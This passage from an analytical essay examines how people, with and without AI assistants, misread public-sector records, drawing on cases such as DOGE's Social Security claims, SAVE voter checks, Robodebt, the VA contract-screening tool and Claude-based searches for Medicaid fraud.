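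There is less evidence from ordinary workplaces, and much of it is self-reported. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a British trial of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, from October to December 2024. The department issued 1,000 licences and analysed diaries from 300 users. People who used Copilot for data analysis estimated that it saved them an average of two hours per task. The estimate fell to 0.6 hours once the department discounted results that nobody used and tasks that people had done only because they had Copilot.

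In February and March 2025, after the pilot, researchers watched six staff members do an Excel exercise with a fictional dataset, three with Copilot and three without. A marker who did not know which of them had Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Excel exercise | With Copilot (3 people) | Without Copilot (3 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Average quality | 1.5 | 2.7 |
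| Average time | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |

The people with Copilot were slower and less accurate, which conflicts with what users had written in their diaries. But six people are too few to establish a general effect, and the department warns that differences in skill could explain the result. An average of 1.5 can't come from three whole-number scores, so either the marker gave half marks or a score is missing. In a separate exercise, staff with Copilot summarised two reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time, though only five people took part.

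The trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports. Colorado's benefits adjudicators all rated their tool useful when it made little measurable difference, and this department's diary-keepers reported savings that did not appear when researchers watched people work. In the diaries, about 43% of users said they had not come across false or misleading information from Copilot, and 22% said they had. Some of those who said no may have missed errors, but we can't tell how many from the diaries.

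### What chat logs leave out

Conversation records avoid the problem of self-reports and cover far more people. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, used automated classifiers to detect 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, in 9,830 conversations from a single week. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

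| User behaviour | Conversations with artifacts compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 points |

People who received artifacts gave more direction but voiced fewer doubts. Identifying missing context is the behaviour most relevant to institutional records, because the meaning of R is an example of such context. One explanation is that polished work looks finished, which fits the fluency account. Anthropic notes that people may also request artifacts for different kinds of task. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about the law, regardless of how polished the answer looks.

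A chat log also leaves out what people do outside the chat. Suppose two newcomers each ask for a list of overpaid households, receive 600 names and type "thanks". One publishes the list, while the other looks up R in the codebook and phones the housing office, but their logs are identical. Anthropic acknowledges that users may run code, test an app or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it to Claude. Because people can open and test artifacts elsewhere, they may do more of this hidden checking with artifacts than with ordinary answers. If so, checking would appear to fall in the logs when it had only moved outside the chat.

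A log can also make checking look more thorough than it was. If a newcomer asks "Are you sure about that total?", a classifier could count her as questioning the assistant. The assistant could then add up the same three rows, get $2,700 again and correctly confirm the sum without checking whether those were the right rows.

Screen recordings can show some of what chat logs miss. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), Hugie, Irger and colleagues recorded ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used an AI agent for about an hour on images they had brought. All ten checked the agent's work by looking at images, and four opened a separate, familiar image viewer where they could zoom in and adjust what they saw. One suspected that the agent had processed an image badly, compared the image with the raw data and found that the agent was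 right.

None of the views the agent produced in these sessions allowed this kind of inspection, so a study that relied on chat logs would have missed much of the most careful checking. The checking also took effort. One biologist got a working view of the results only 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. A newcomer with a deadline might give up much sooner, especially without a specific reason to doubt the result.

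### Which checks need domain knowledge

For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations. Most said they did not fully trust the models they used, and many described how they verified results. The table shows some of their checks applied to the household with three $900 entries.

| Check | Mentioned by | What a newcomer would find |
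|---|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | 8 of 18 | A total of $2,700, which is the kind of overpayment she was looking for |
| Check a few data points | 5 of 18 | Three genuine entries, one of them with an R beside it |
| Look at descriptive statistics | 5 of 18 | A minimum and maximum payment of $900, both within the limit |
| Run the code | 4 of 18 | The code works and returns $2,700 |
| Read through the code | 2 of 18 | The code adds the amounts, as she intended |
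| Consult a trusted outside source | 2 of 18 | R marks a reversal, if the source is the codebook |

People recalled these checks in interviews, so the counts may not reflect how often they do them. Most of the checks require care or technical skill but little knowledge of the institution. They can catch invented rows, broken filters and bad arithmetic, which are common complaints about AI analyses. But four of the six would leave the newcomer with the wrong total and more reason to believe it. Checking a few data points could help if she noticed the R and wondered what it meant.

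Looking up R doesn't require domain knowledge either, only access to the codebook. Domain knowledge matters earlier, because it gives someone a reason to look. A caseworker would find it strange for one household to receive three full payments in ten days, but a newcomer who expects to find overpayments would not.

Errors of this kind may be common when agents analyse data. In a small user study of a system for supervising data-science agents, *MUSE* (2026) classified 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes as unverified assumptions about the schema (how a dataset is structured). A further 16% came from failing to inspect missing data. Looking at the columns and blanks would probably catch some of these mistakes, but catching others would require knowing what the columns represent.

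Technical checks can make a misreading more persuasive. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes an invented analyst who asks an AI whether reading scores changed over time. The AI finds a sudden shift and presents it with the usual statistical diagnostics. But the test had changed in 2023 to one with a different scale and different cut-offs for "proficient". The AI calculated the shift correctly from real data, and the diagnostics don't reveal the problem. Someone who works in schools might remember that the test changed, but an outsider would have to ask whether the scores meant the same thing throughout.

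Five of the ten biologists visibly used this kind of knowledge. One saw a quality warning about part of an image and knew it was justified, because the lab had run out of the antibody needed to produce a real signal there. The researcher remembered how the data were produced, much as a caseworker might remember the week when the bank returned a batch of payments.

But Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the biologists' final analyses were correct, so we can't tell from their study how often this knowledge led to the right conclusion. In at least one case it led to the wrong one. When the agent flagged some unusually large cells, one biologist decided that they were simply big and that size depends on the tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cell boundaries. The same biologist later listed large cells as a reason to question a result. A caseworker could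 make a similar mistake with the 15 households left after removing reversals, by assuming from long experience that each must have had an approved exception and never opening the files.

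## Public-sector misreadings with no known assistant

People confidently misread institutional records long before today's AI assistants existed, as Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan show. The other three cases in this section date from 2025 and 2026, and published accounts of them don't mention an assistant, though someone may have used one without saying so. All five cases involve governments, which had access to codebooks, auditors and experienced staff.

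### Social Security and the missing deaths

In February 2025 Elon Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House effort to cut spending. He said a quick look at the records of Social Security, the US public pension system, had turned up people who were 150 years old. He then posted a chart of everyone in the database whose "death field" was set to false, grouped by age. Fox News' *Elon Musk says millions in Social Security database* reported that the chart included more than 20 million people aged 100 or over. Musk joked that vampires might be collecting Social Security, and President Trump said the government might be paying "maybe millions" of them.

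The claim rests on the assumptions that the agency considers anyone without a recorded death to be alive, and that everyone in the file receives money. The file was probably the Numident, which holds a record for everyone ever issued a Social Security number, including five-year-olds and workers who died in 1950.

Sherman and Czopek (2025) point out in *Elon Musk's chart doesn't prove millions of centenarians fraudulently get Social Security* that the chart's age groups add up to more than 398 million people, while the country has about 341 million and Social Security pays benefits to about 68 million. The file therefore couldn't be a list of people receiving benefits. When users of his site raised the total, Musk replied that it might be the biggest fraud in history.

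Lee Dudek, whom Trump had just made acting commissioner, corrected the claim on 19 February in the Social Security Administration's *Statement from Lee Dudek, Acting Commissioner, about Commitment to Agency Transparency* (2025). He explained that the people in the chart had no date of death on their records and were "not necessarily receiving benefits". Trump raised the figures again in a speech to Congress two weeks later. The next day the agency released *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), in which Dudek thanked the president for highlighting the inconsistencies. The release also repeated that the people "may not be receiving benefits".

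Both statements could have been stronger, because the agency's inspector general had already counted the records involved. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death recorded on the Numident. About 44,000 of them, or 0.2%, were receiving payments, and some of those were presumably alive, since the Census Bureau estimated that the country had about 86,000 people aged 100 or more. The auditors thought most of the 18.9 million had died decades ago, before electronic death reporting. In other cases the agency knew about the death but had recorded it elsewhere. When one woman born in 1917 died in 2005, staff stopped her pension and entered the date in her payment record but not on the Numident.

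Matching the list against the payment records, as the auditors did, would have caught the error. An outsider could have used public totals instead. *150-Year-Olds Aren’t Getting Social Security* (Munnell, 2025) compares the 56 million payments going to retired workers and their spouses, widows and widowers with the 59 million Americans aged 65 or over. If 21 million of those payments went to dead people, only 35 million would go to the living, leaving about 24 million older Americans without a pension.

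The missing dates were still a problem. The auditors found that employers and individuals had reported $8.5 billion in earnings over five years under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over, which suggests that other people may have been using those numbers. The agency had declined to fix the records, partly because doing so would cost an estimated $5.5 million to $9.7 million and partly because it might mark living people as dead. Sherman and Czopek also cite an earlier audit that found $298 million in payments after death to about 24,000 beneficiaries between 1998 and 2019. According to the newsletter essay *What dead people?*, DOGE announced in May 2025 that it had marked about 12.3 million people aged 120 or over as dead, roughly what the auditors had asked for.

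The auditors had themselves worked from an incomplete file without realising it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015) put the number of people that old with no recorded death at 6.5 million. According to a footnote in the 2023 audit, this figure was too low because the earlier extract had accidentally included only records with certain codes from before 1972. The new count was 10.9 million people born in 1899 or earlier. The auditors were not novices of either kind, and their main conclusion still held.

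### The 1875 explanation

Many of Musk's critics attributed the 150-year-olds to COBOL, a mid-20th-century programming language that Social Security still uses. They said COBOL stores a missing date as 20 May 1875, the date of an international treaty on the metre, so anyone with an unknown birthday would appear to be 150 in 2025.

The explanation spread from social media into news reports. *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?* (Jacobson, 2025) attributed it to social media commenters and reported that experts found it plausible. *New Social Security chief contradicts Trump’s claims* (Hussein, 2025) stated as fact that some entries with missing birth dates default to a date about 150 years ago. It added that Dudek "seemed to confirm" that default settings had caused the confusion, although his statement mentioned only missing dates of death. Brookings'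 *DOGE is disrupting Social Security* also repeated the explanation.

The evidence doesn't support a shared birth date as an explanation for the 20 million. If the database gave millions of people the same birth date, they would all be the same age, either 149 or 150 depending on how DOGE calculated it. Musk's chart had about 3.9 million people aged 130–139, 3.5 million aged 140–149 and 1.3 million aged 150–159, with no bulge in either of the last two groups. FactCheck.org makes this argument in *Trump, Musk Exaggerate Scale of Improper Social Security Payments to the Dead* and concludes that the auditors' account is far more likely. Ten-year age groups could still hide a small cluster at one age.

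Social Security had published a 1% sample of its earnings records, which allowed a finer check. The iter.ca blog post *There is no 1875 epoch* plotted the birth years in that sample and found no spike at 1875. The agency's notes on the sample also describe some birth years as missing, so its systems could leave a birth year blank without substituting 1875. Chaney's *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation*, a programmer's account openly hostile to Musk's critics, adds that COBOL has no date type and no default date. The 1875 date comes from a 2004 edition of an international standard for writing dates, which mentioned the treaty only to specify which calendar it was using.

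The theory also addresses the wrong field. It explains missing birth dates, while Musk's chart showed people with missing death dates.

The critics were right that errors of this general type occur. Compson (2011), in *The 2006 Earnings Public-Use Microdata File*, reports that a coding error had given many people in Social Security's earnings data a birth year of 1900. But the critics had a plausible error in mind and did not check whether it applied to these records, which is much the same mistake as Musk's. They were right that the government was not paying millions of dead people, but their reason for thinking so was probably wrong. Someone who learned from this episode that 1875 means a blank birth date could go on to misread a genuine 1875 birth date in another file.

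### Personal care in New York

In March 2026 Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, announced a fraud investigation into New York's Medicaid programme. He said in a video and a letter to the governor that the programme had provided about 5 million people with personal care (help with tasks such as bathing and preparing meals) in the previous year. That would be almost three-quarters of the state's 6.8 million enrollees. In April CMS admitted to the Associated Press that the true figure was about 450,000, or 6% to 7% of enrollees. *Trump administration admits a glaring error* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the agency said it had misidentified how New York applies billing codes.

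The analysts implicitly assumed that New York used a code the way they expected. Suppose a state used one code for several kinds of home visit. An analyst who counted everyone with that code would include many people who had never needed help with bathing, and the total could be eleven times too high even if the arithmetic was correct.

Oz called the figure "unheard of" but took it as evidence about New York, when it was also a reason to doubt the analysis. States often use billing codes differently, and no state is known to give personal care to most of its enrollees, so a misread code was the likelier explanation even before anyone looked further. Michael Kinnucan, a health policy analyst whose work had drawn attention to the error, told the Associated Press that a phone call could have cleared it up.

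CMS said it had refined its method and would work with New York to validate the data. The investigation continued on other grounds, including the state's high spending per beneficiary and the number of personal care aides it employs. Health analysts attribute the spending to high local costs and a deliberate policy of generous home care. The mistake doesn't settle that dispute, since a state serving 450,000 people could still have fraud among them.

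CMS as an organisation knows Medicaid billing better than almost anyone. But the person who ran the query may have known much less, or may have known other states' records well and assumed New York's worked the same way.

### Citizenship checks on voter rolls

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) is a US government tool for looking up a person's immigration or citizenship status. Officials mostly used it to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, after an order from Trump, the government added Social Security data and let states check whole voter rolls at once. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained a recording in which a federal official said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

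The claim that the voters SAVE flagged were probably not citizens depended on their recorded status being up to date. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and Putterman (2026) explains in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* that the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to come in and report the change. SAVE checks the Social Security data first. If that data shows a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it can't always find the right person in them.

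Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. It then told counties to block the flagged voters from voting while the state investigated.

| County | Flagged at first | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 proved they were citizens, 14 had said on their forms that they were not, and 58 remained unresolved |
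| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 had already given proof of citizenship to the state's driving-licence agency |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 remained on a revised list |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 33 remained on a revised list |

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the Texas counties with flagged voters and got usable data from 97. More than 5% of the people flagged there proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because a citizen who ignored or never received the letter counts as unresolved. In Denton County, the share of wrong flags is between 14% (if all the unresolved voters are noncitizens) and 83% (if they are all citizens).

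Paper records sometimes showed immediately that a flag was wrong. The second person on Boone County's list had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, and the county clerk found a staff member's initials on his form. Texas officials could have compared the list with driving-licence records, which often include proof of citizenship, but at first the state didn't do this or tell counties to. It asked for the comparison in May 2026, more than six months after announcing the results. The Texas Tribune reports that the state then told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship the licence records confirmed. By then counties had cancelled the registrations of people who had not answered within 30 days, though nobody had a total for how many were citizens. The state's elections director said most of SAVE's data had agreed with the licence records.

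US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, accepts that the tool can't always find the latest status of people born abroad. Brian Broderick, who leads its verification division, said the work was neither reckless nor untested and that states must decide what to do when SAVE can't confirm citizenship. The agency also told PolitiFact, which published Putterman's article, that it manually checks for inconsistencies when the tool flags people who say they are citizens. Texas said it had not reviewed the flags before sending them to counties because it is not an investigative agency. Some county officials, who received little guidance, wrote to everyone on their list. Federal, state and county officials could therefore all act on the status data without anyone checking that they were current.

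Utah did more checking before it made an announcement. According to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, officials compared 2 million voters with driving-licence records, which left 71,314 whose status was unclear. A check in SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a staff review reduced it to 486. The state wrote to those 486 people, got 52 replies, and confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. Most of the 486 did not reply, so there may have been more. But a newcomer who had treated all 8,836 as noncitizens would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

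### Why an accurate test can produce a poor list

A tool can be right about almost every voter and still be wrong about half of the people it flags. This happens when the thing it looks for is rare. Let N be the number of voters and p the share who are truly ineligible. The tool flags a share d of the ineligible voters and, by mistake, a share f of the eligible ones. Then:

share of flags that are right = (N × p × d) / (N × p × d + N × (1 − p) × f)

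The following rates are invented. A state has 18 million voters, of whom 1,800 are ineligible. The tool detects 90% of them, which is 1,620 people. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other nearly 18 million voters, which adds about 1,800 names. Of the roughly 3,420 people on the list, 1,620, or about 47%, are ineligible.

A newcomer who hears that the tool clears 99.99% of eligible voters may wrongly conclude that a flagged voter is 99.99% likely to be ineligible. The 99.99% is a share of eligible voters, but the chance that a flagged voter is ineligible depends on the share of flagged voters who are ineligible. That share also depends on how many ineligible voters there are, which is what the state was trying to find out.

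| Truly ineligible voters | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 162 | About 1,800 | 8% |
| 1,800 | 1,620 | About 1,800 | 47% |
| 18,000 | 16,200 | About 1,800 | 90% |

Checking the list against a second source can make it much more accurate. If driving-licence records cleared 90% of the wrongly flagged voters and none of the ineligible ones, the list would contain 1,620 right names and 180 wrong ones, so 90% of it would be correct. The second source has to be independent of the first, because checking the same voters against the same outdated data would produce the same 1,800 mistakes.

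The formula also assumes that mistakes fall evenly on all eligible voters, but outdated status data mainly affect people who have become citizens. If 900,000 of the invented state's voters were naturalised citizens and all 1,800 mistakes fell on them, their risk would be 0.2%, or 20 times the average. Checking only voters who already seem doubtful, as with Missouri's shorter list, should make flags more reliable because a larger share of those voters should be ineligible. But if they seem doubtful because an old record describes them as noncitizens, the list will include more of the people about whom SAVE is most likely to be wrong. In St. Louis County, 558 of the 691 flagged voters, or 81%, came off the list.

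### Robodebt and MiDAS

Governments have also built mistaken assumptions into automated programs. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

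Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her annual income is A$26,000.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Income per fortnight after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total is right, but the fortnightly average is wrong both for the fortnights she worked and for those she didn't. She claimed benefits only while she was out of work, and truthfully reported no income. The average makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have disqualified her, the scheme would demand A$6,500 that she does not owe. The average also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she was not claiming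 then.

Payslips or bank statements would have settled the matter, but the government made the people it accused find them, sometimes years later. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay more than A$700 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system it used from 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, and sent a questionnaire to people whose figures did not match. It treated many mismatches and failures to reply as fraud, on the hidden assumption that they showed an intention to cheat. Some of the letters went to online accounts that people no longer opened. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed more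 than 22,000 fraud findings made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Staff could have caught many of these errors by phoning the worker and the employer. Michigan stopped making such findings automatically in 2015, refunded about $21 million, and settled a lawsuit for $20 million in 2022.

### Selection, haste and motive

These cases became public because the errors had serious consequences and someone could prove them. Auditors had access to Social Security's payment records, and county clerks had the voters' forms. A newcomer who misreads an obscure grant list may never meet anyone who can prove the mistake. Nobody has counted the correct analyses of the same records, so these cases don't show how often people misread them.

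For the same reason, we could learn little about whether assistants help by comparing these cases with later ones that involve assistants. Suppose people do 1,000 analyses without an assistant and misread the records in 50, and the press reports five of those. Assistants then make analysis easier, so people do 4,000 and misread the records in 100. Reporters are keen to find mistakes made with AI, and they report 20. Reported cases have quadrupled even though the rate of misreading has halved, from 5% to 2.5%.

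The cases also can't be used to measure overconfidence. Musk and Oz sounded certain, but public statements aren't a reliable measure of confidence because politicians may say more than they privately believe.

Ignorance of the records is only one possible cause of these misreadings. ProPublica reports that when DOGE's team arrived at Social Security, the first goal on its whiteboard was "Find fraud. Quickly." According to agency officials, the 21-year-old programmer who produced the table behind Musk's chart said that he knew the people in it were not receiving benefits and had tried to tell Musk. If so, the newcomer had read the records correctly and the error arose higher up. A better codebook or a more careful assistant might not have prevented it. Robodebt was similar in that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

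But an analyst at the agency also told ProPublica that she had to explain repeatedly to another member of the team why death records were missing for so many very old people. When many of them were born, states did not yet send birth and death records to federal officials. That does sound like a domain novice struggling with unfamiliar records. Ignorance, haste and a wish to find fraud all seem to have been present at the agency in the same few weeks, and the published accounts don't show how much each contributed.

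## Analyses of public records made with an assistant

In three American cases from 2025 and 2026, people used an assistant on institutional records, and published accounts give enough detail to separate the model's mistakes from those of the user and the institution. Two cases involve staff of DOGE, the cost-cutting effort behind the Social Security claims. In the third, the government released a file of Medicaid spending and invited the public to look for fraud in it.

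### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to military veterans, has about 76,000 contracts. To help review them, DOGE enlisted Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience but none in health care or government. ProPublica reports that he started on 17 March and finished a first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code.

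The tool ran an OpenAI model on each contract in two passes. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value from the opening 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. The second pass used the same text to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica, Lavingia's tool sometimes gave the model an outdated version of a contract, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia could have avoided both mistakes by taking the values from USASpending, a public database of federal spending. The errors were also easy to spot without knowing anything about hospitals, since the values added up to about $37.4 billion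 and a count of repeated values would have shown $34 million about 1,100 times.

The decisions about what to cancel were harder to check because the prompt left its main terms undefined. It exempted "direct patient care" but did not define "core medical/benefits", a "necessary consultant" or a reasonable price. It also included an instruction to identify DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) programmes, with no definition of DEI. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as work that VA staff could easily take over. Lavingia later acknowledged that outside firms might do some of this work better and that a hiring freeze prevented the department from recruiting people to do it.

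| Contract flagged | The model's reason | What the reason missed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service | It is far removed from patient care, and staff could probably provide it | The department cannot work without an internet connection |
| Checks on medical records and billing | They are essential, but a "soft service" | The prompt did not make clear which soft services to keep |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | Nothing shows clinical support, so the work is presumably administrative | Staff use the lifts to move patients safely |

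For the ceiling lifts, the model had marked every field "not found" and still called the contract "munchable". It inferred from the missing information that the department didn't need the service, much as a newcomer to a register might read a blank as "no". Lavingia's design had given it only the first few pages. He said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. A newer one could process every page and would probably misread fewer numbers, but it would still lack information about which services a particular hospital could do without.

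ProPublica also found that all the clarifications in the prompt that responded to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set of these clarifications probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only for too few flags makes a tool more likely to flag contracts, whether or not it makes the tool more accurate.

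Both Lavingia and the department said people checked the results. Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, they corrected wrong values, and nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

It's hard to tell how good that review was. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters. But this happened before Lavingia arrived, so it doesn't show how staff treated his list. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments.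 The department may have cancelled them for other reasons.

Lavingia doesn't sound overconfident in these interviews. He said he was sure the code had made mistakes and that he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. But he said this after leaving DOGE, and nobody recorded how sure he was of the list when he handed it over. The people who received it may have been surer than he was, since a ranked list with dollar values doesn't show its author's doubts.

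### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, libraries and community organisations. In 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh, helped choose which NEH grants to end. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, and ACLS has published a list of the court exhibits.

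One exhibit is a spreadsheet for which Fox submitted descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. For each grant, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested an answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. The prompt did not define DEI.

"Relate at all" is a very broad test. A history of a segregated school relates to diversity whether or not the project promotes any present-day policy. ChatGPT could therefore have answered the question correctly every time and still produced a misleading list. If 50 of 1,000 grants paid for diversity programmes and another 250 paid for studies of subjects such as slavery or women's suffrage, a model that answered Fox's question perfectly would write "Yes" 300 times. Anyone who read the result as a list of diversity programmes would be wrong about 250 of the 300, or 83%.

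The exhibit list shows how easily the meaning can shift. It describes a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers as output from a prompt asking whether grants "promote DEI", a narrower question than the one Fox is shown to have asked.

Fox also sorted grants without relying on ChatGPT's judgement. He made a list of keywords, including "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", to find what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". NEH staff, who knew the grants, had flagged some only as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology, but Fox marked all of these as involving DEI. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) also reports that DOGE staff described using both ChatGPT and keywords.

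The government ended more than 1,400 grants, and Fox's spreadsheet contained 1,162 descriptions. Even if ChatGPT had answered "Yes" to every description and each "Yes" had led to a termination, those answers could not account for about 240 of the terminations.

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). The law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), adds that she barred the government from spending the money, more than $100 million, on anything else. RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* notes that the order did not require immediate payment.

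McMahon also noted how little Fox and Cavanaugh understood the grants. But the main findings concern the government's powers and its use of characteristics such as race and gender, not the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, so more accurate answers would probably not have made the terminations lawful.

The agency had staff who could have checked the list, but their knowledge of the grants did not stop the terminations. The exhibits include a spreadsheet with staff annotations and another in which two senior officials recommended grants to keep. Accounts differ on who cancelled the grants. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* states that one of those officials, acting chair Michael McDonald, did so relying on information from subordinates. But NEH's chief information officer told some grant holders that DOGE had cancelled their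 award without staff realising.

DOGE was looking for grants to cut, so this case is more than a misreading of records. A user who wants a long list has little reason to worry that the question is too broad. ChatGPT gave Fox a quick, uniform reason for each row, which could make the spreadsheet look like the product of more than a thousand individual reviews. We can't tell from this whether he believed the answers or would have chosen different grants without them.

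### The gaps in the Medicaid file

The Medicaid file is closer to what an ordinary newcomer would work with, because anyone could download it. Its official description, HHS's *Medicaid Provider Spending*, lists "outlier detection" among the uses. HFMA reports that when DOGE released the file in February 2026, it said the data would have made it easy to detect a large autism-related fraud in Minnesota. DOGE made that claim in hindsight, and finding a provider already known to be fraudulent is much easier than picking it out from roughly 1.8 million others.

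Each row of the file covers one combination of billing provider, servicing provider, procedure code and month, and gives the number of claims, the number of patients and the total paid. KFF lists several things the file leaves out. *Over easy or undercooked?* (Davis, 2026) and Milliman's *HHS’s Medicaid provider spending data* (2026) explain how some of these gaps can mislead people looking for fraud.

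| Feature of the file | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| No diagnoses | A clinic that treats a rare disease with costly drugs looks as if it overcharges |
| No enrolment figures | Spending rises because more people joined Medicaid, but it looks as if providers are billing more for the same people |
| No place of service or other billing details | Overnight care looks like overpriced daytime care |
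| No units or exact dates | One claim may cover a single visit or several weeks of care |
| Government agencies listed as providers | A health department that pays many providers looks like one enormous provider |
| Codes of unequal breadth | One personal care code covers anything from 15 minutes to a day, while psychotherapy has separate codes for different lengths of visit |
| Patients counted separately in each row | Someone who receives two services in a month counts twice in a total |

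Comparing states is also risky. Davis found that providers based in Utah appeared to receive $250 million less in 2023 than providers based in Alaska, although Utah had almost 200,000 more people on Medicaid. The file may be missing many payments made through Utah's private Medicaid insurers, but the states' payment rates could also differ.

The officials who released the file misread it too. *Before You Cry 'Fraud'*, by Guyer, Herring and Nolan, describes a chart in which the officials presented personal care as the largest driver of Medicaid spending. Personal care made up about 2.5% of total Medicaid spending in 2023, and the file covers only about a fifth of that total. The following month, CMS made an elevenfold error about personal care in New York.

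AcademyHealth, an organisation for health researchers, criticised the lack of a user guide. HHS's description warns that the data are only as accurate as each state's submissions, and refers readers to an atlas of known problems. But it gives no example of an outlier with an innocent explanation, which someone searching for fraud needs most.

### Two searches for fraud with Claude

Two people published accounts of using Anthropic's Claude to search the file for fraud. Both produced long, detailed results in about five hours, but they treated unusual figures very differently.

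DoltHub, a database company, published an analysis by an agent running on Claude. The agent scored providers on five signals, including an average payment above $15,000 per claim and more than $10 million billed under three or fewer procedure codes. It then searched the web for information about the top ten providers on its list.

| The agent's verdict | Providers |
|---|---|
| False positive, or likely to be one | 4 |
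| Borderline | 2 |
| Suspicious, or a real risk | 4 |

The provider ranked first triggered three signals, but the agent marked it as a likely false positive because it was a residential centre for people with disabilities, and such centres may bill for everything under a single daily or bundled rate. Two other likely false positives supplied very expensive haemophilia drugs, and a fourth was a county psychiatric hospital. A newcomer may lack this kind of domain knowledge, and a simple ranking would have left all four on the list of suspects.

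The agent was less careful with another provider, which received an average of about $15,800 per claim for community support. The agent compared this with typical rates of $50 to $200 a day and concluded that the payments were far too high. But Davis warns that payment per claim can mislead, because some providers put many days of care on one claim.

The agent's other figures allow a fairer, though still rough, comparison. It reported about $39,500 per patient, but the file counts patients separately each month and cannot link the same person across months. The $39,500 is therefore the payment per patient per month, or about $1,300 a day if patients received care every day. That is six to seven times the top of the range the agent quoted, rather than 79 times. The remaining difference could come from unusually intensive care, a local payment rule, bad data or fraud, and the file lacks the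 detail to tell which.

Some of the agent's other evidence had little to do with the bills. It noted that one provider shared an office building with a company that a news site had investigated. It rated another provider a "real risk" partly because of an old settlement, found on the web, that involved a different drug. The agent had not found a new case in the data.

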